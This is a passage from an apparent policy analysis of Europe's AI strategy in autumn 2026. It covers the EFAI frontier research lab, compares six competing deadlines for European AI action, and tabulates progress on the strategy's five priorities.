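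EFAI may not be an attempt to catch up. The Élysée's text has a heading that begins "Beyond Large Language Models" and describes research too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* instead presents the laboratory as a way to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. If the Élysée's description is more accurate, EFAI could keep good researchers in Europe and perhaps find a new approach, but it will do little to reduce that reliance before 2030. The strategy's objection to half-hearted attempts at catching up would then not apply to it.

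EFAI also seems to predate the warning. France, Germany and the Commission announced a very similar project, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that it was due to launch in late March. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed that project as a sign that European governments took frontier AI seriously, and said the challenge was to carry it out properly. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, as seems very likely, it started eight months late. Telecompaper expects operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The countries first need approval for the joint legal body that will run it, which the Commission has promised to speed up.

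Two other announcements from the same day are further from a decision. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that eight European groups had joined forces to "win the AI race". The summit also produced a second Paris call, on industry, which the French presidency (the Élysée) published as *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). It has little in common with the November call on AI safety, which also came from Paris.

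### Comparing the deadlines

By December at least six deadlines were in circulation, and they differ in what has to happen by the end.

| Who set it | Period | Ends | What it is for | If it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's AI experts, 15 July | One to two years | July 2027 to July 2028 | A "decisive" period for Europe | No fixed event |
| The strategy, 14 September | "This year" | 31 December 2026 | Starting far-reaching action | Fewer options each month |
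| The Next Web's headline, 14 September | One year | 14 September 2027 | "Acting" on AI | No fixed event |
| Vestager, late September | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | Building, developing and buying differently | The window closes |
| The54, 15 October | The current budget talks | Start of 2028 | Dedicated money for AI | By its account, nothing new before 2035 |
| Snabe, 30 November | 12 to 18 months | November 2027 to May 2028 | Catching up with the US and China | Europe stays behind |

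Three of them coincide around the start of 2028. The new EU budget starts on 1 January 2028, within both Snabe's period and the Commission experts' period. This could be a coincidence, but people who work with EU institutions naturally think in terms of the budget calendar, so the agreement is weak evidence that something in AI itself will change then.

Euronews presented Snabe's deadline as the time Europe has left to catch up, which is hard to take literally. A company that began planning a large data centre on the day of his report would probably open it around the end of 2030, more than two years after his later date. The weaker claim in the Greek report, that the next 12 to 18 months are critical, makes more sense because governments could take the main decisions in that time and factories could start using AI that already exists.

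Of the six deadlines, only The54's falls on a date when something legally changes. The strategy's is the easiest to meet, since it only requires a start. EFAI and the gigafactory tender already count as a start on a generous reading, but not on a stricter one, because the EU had planned both before the strategy was finished and neither is among its five first priorities.

### The five priorities in early December

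There were more appeals and meetings than decisions on the five priorities that autumn. In the table, a step counts as a decision only if it commits money, changes a rule or gives an institution something it can use.

| Priority | Decisions from mid-September to early December 2026 | Promised or pending |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance of willing member states for supply chains | None known. Seven countries did launch EFAI, which shows that a small group can act together, but on research | No date for an alliance |
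| AI expertise and technology in the EU's institutions | ENISA gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in September. No large new hiring programme is known | More specialists for the AI Office |
| Easier construction of data centres | None that speeds it up. EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-sized gigafactories to February 2027 | Cloud and AI Development Act, still in the legislative procedure; gigafactory winners, due in 2027; von der Leyen's financing proposal |
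| Hardening of critical infrastructure | No major new measure known. ENISA can use Mythos to look for flaws | Carrying out the Commission's July plan on AI and cybersecurity |
| World market leadership in AI assurance | None known | Outside testing "where appropriate" under the Paris Call; the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems |
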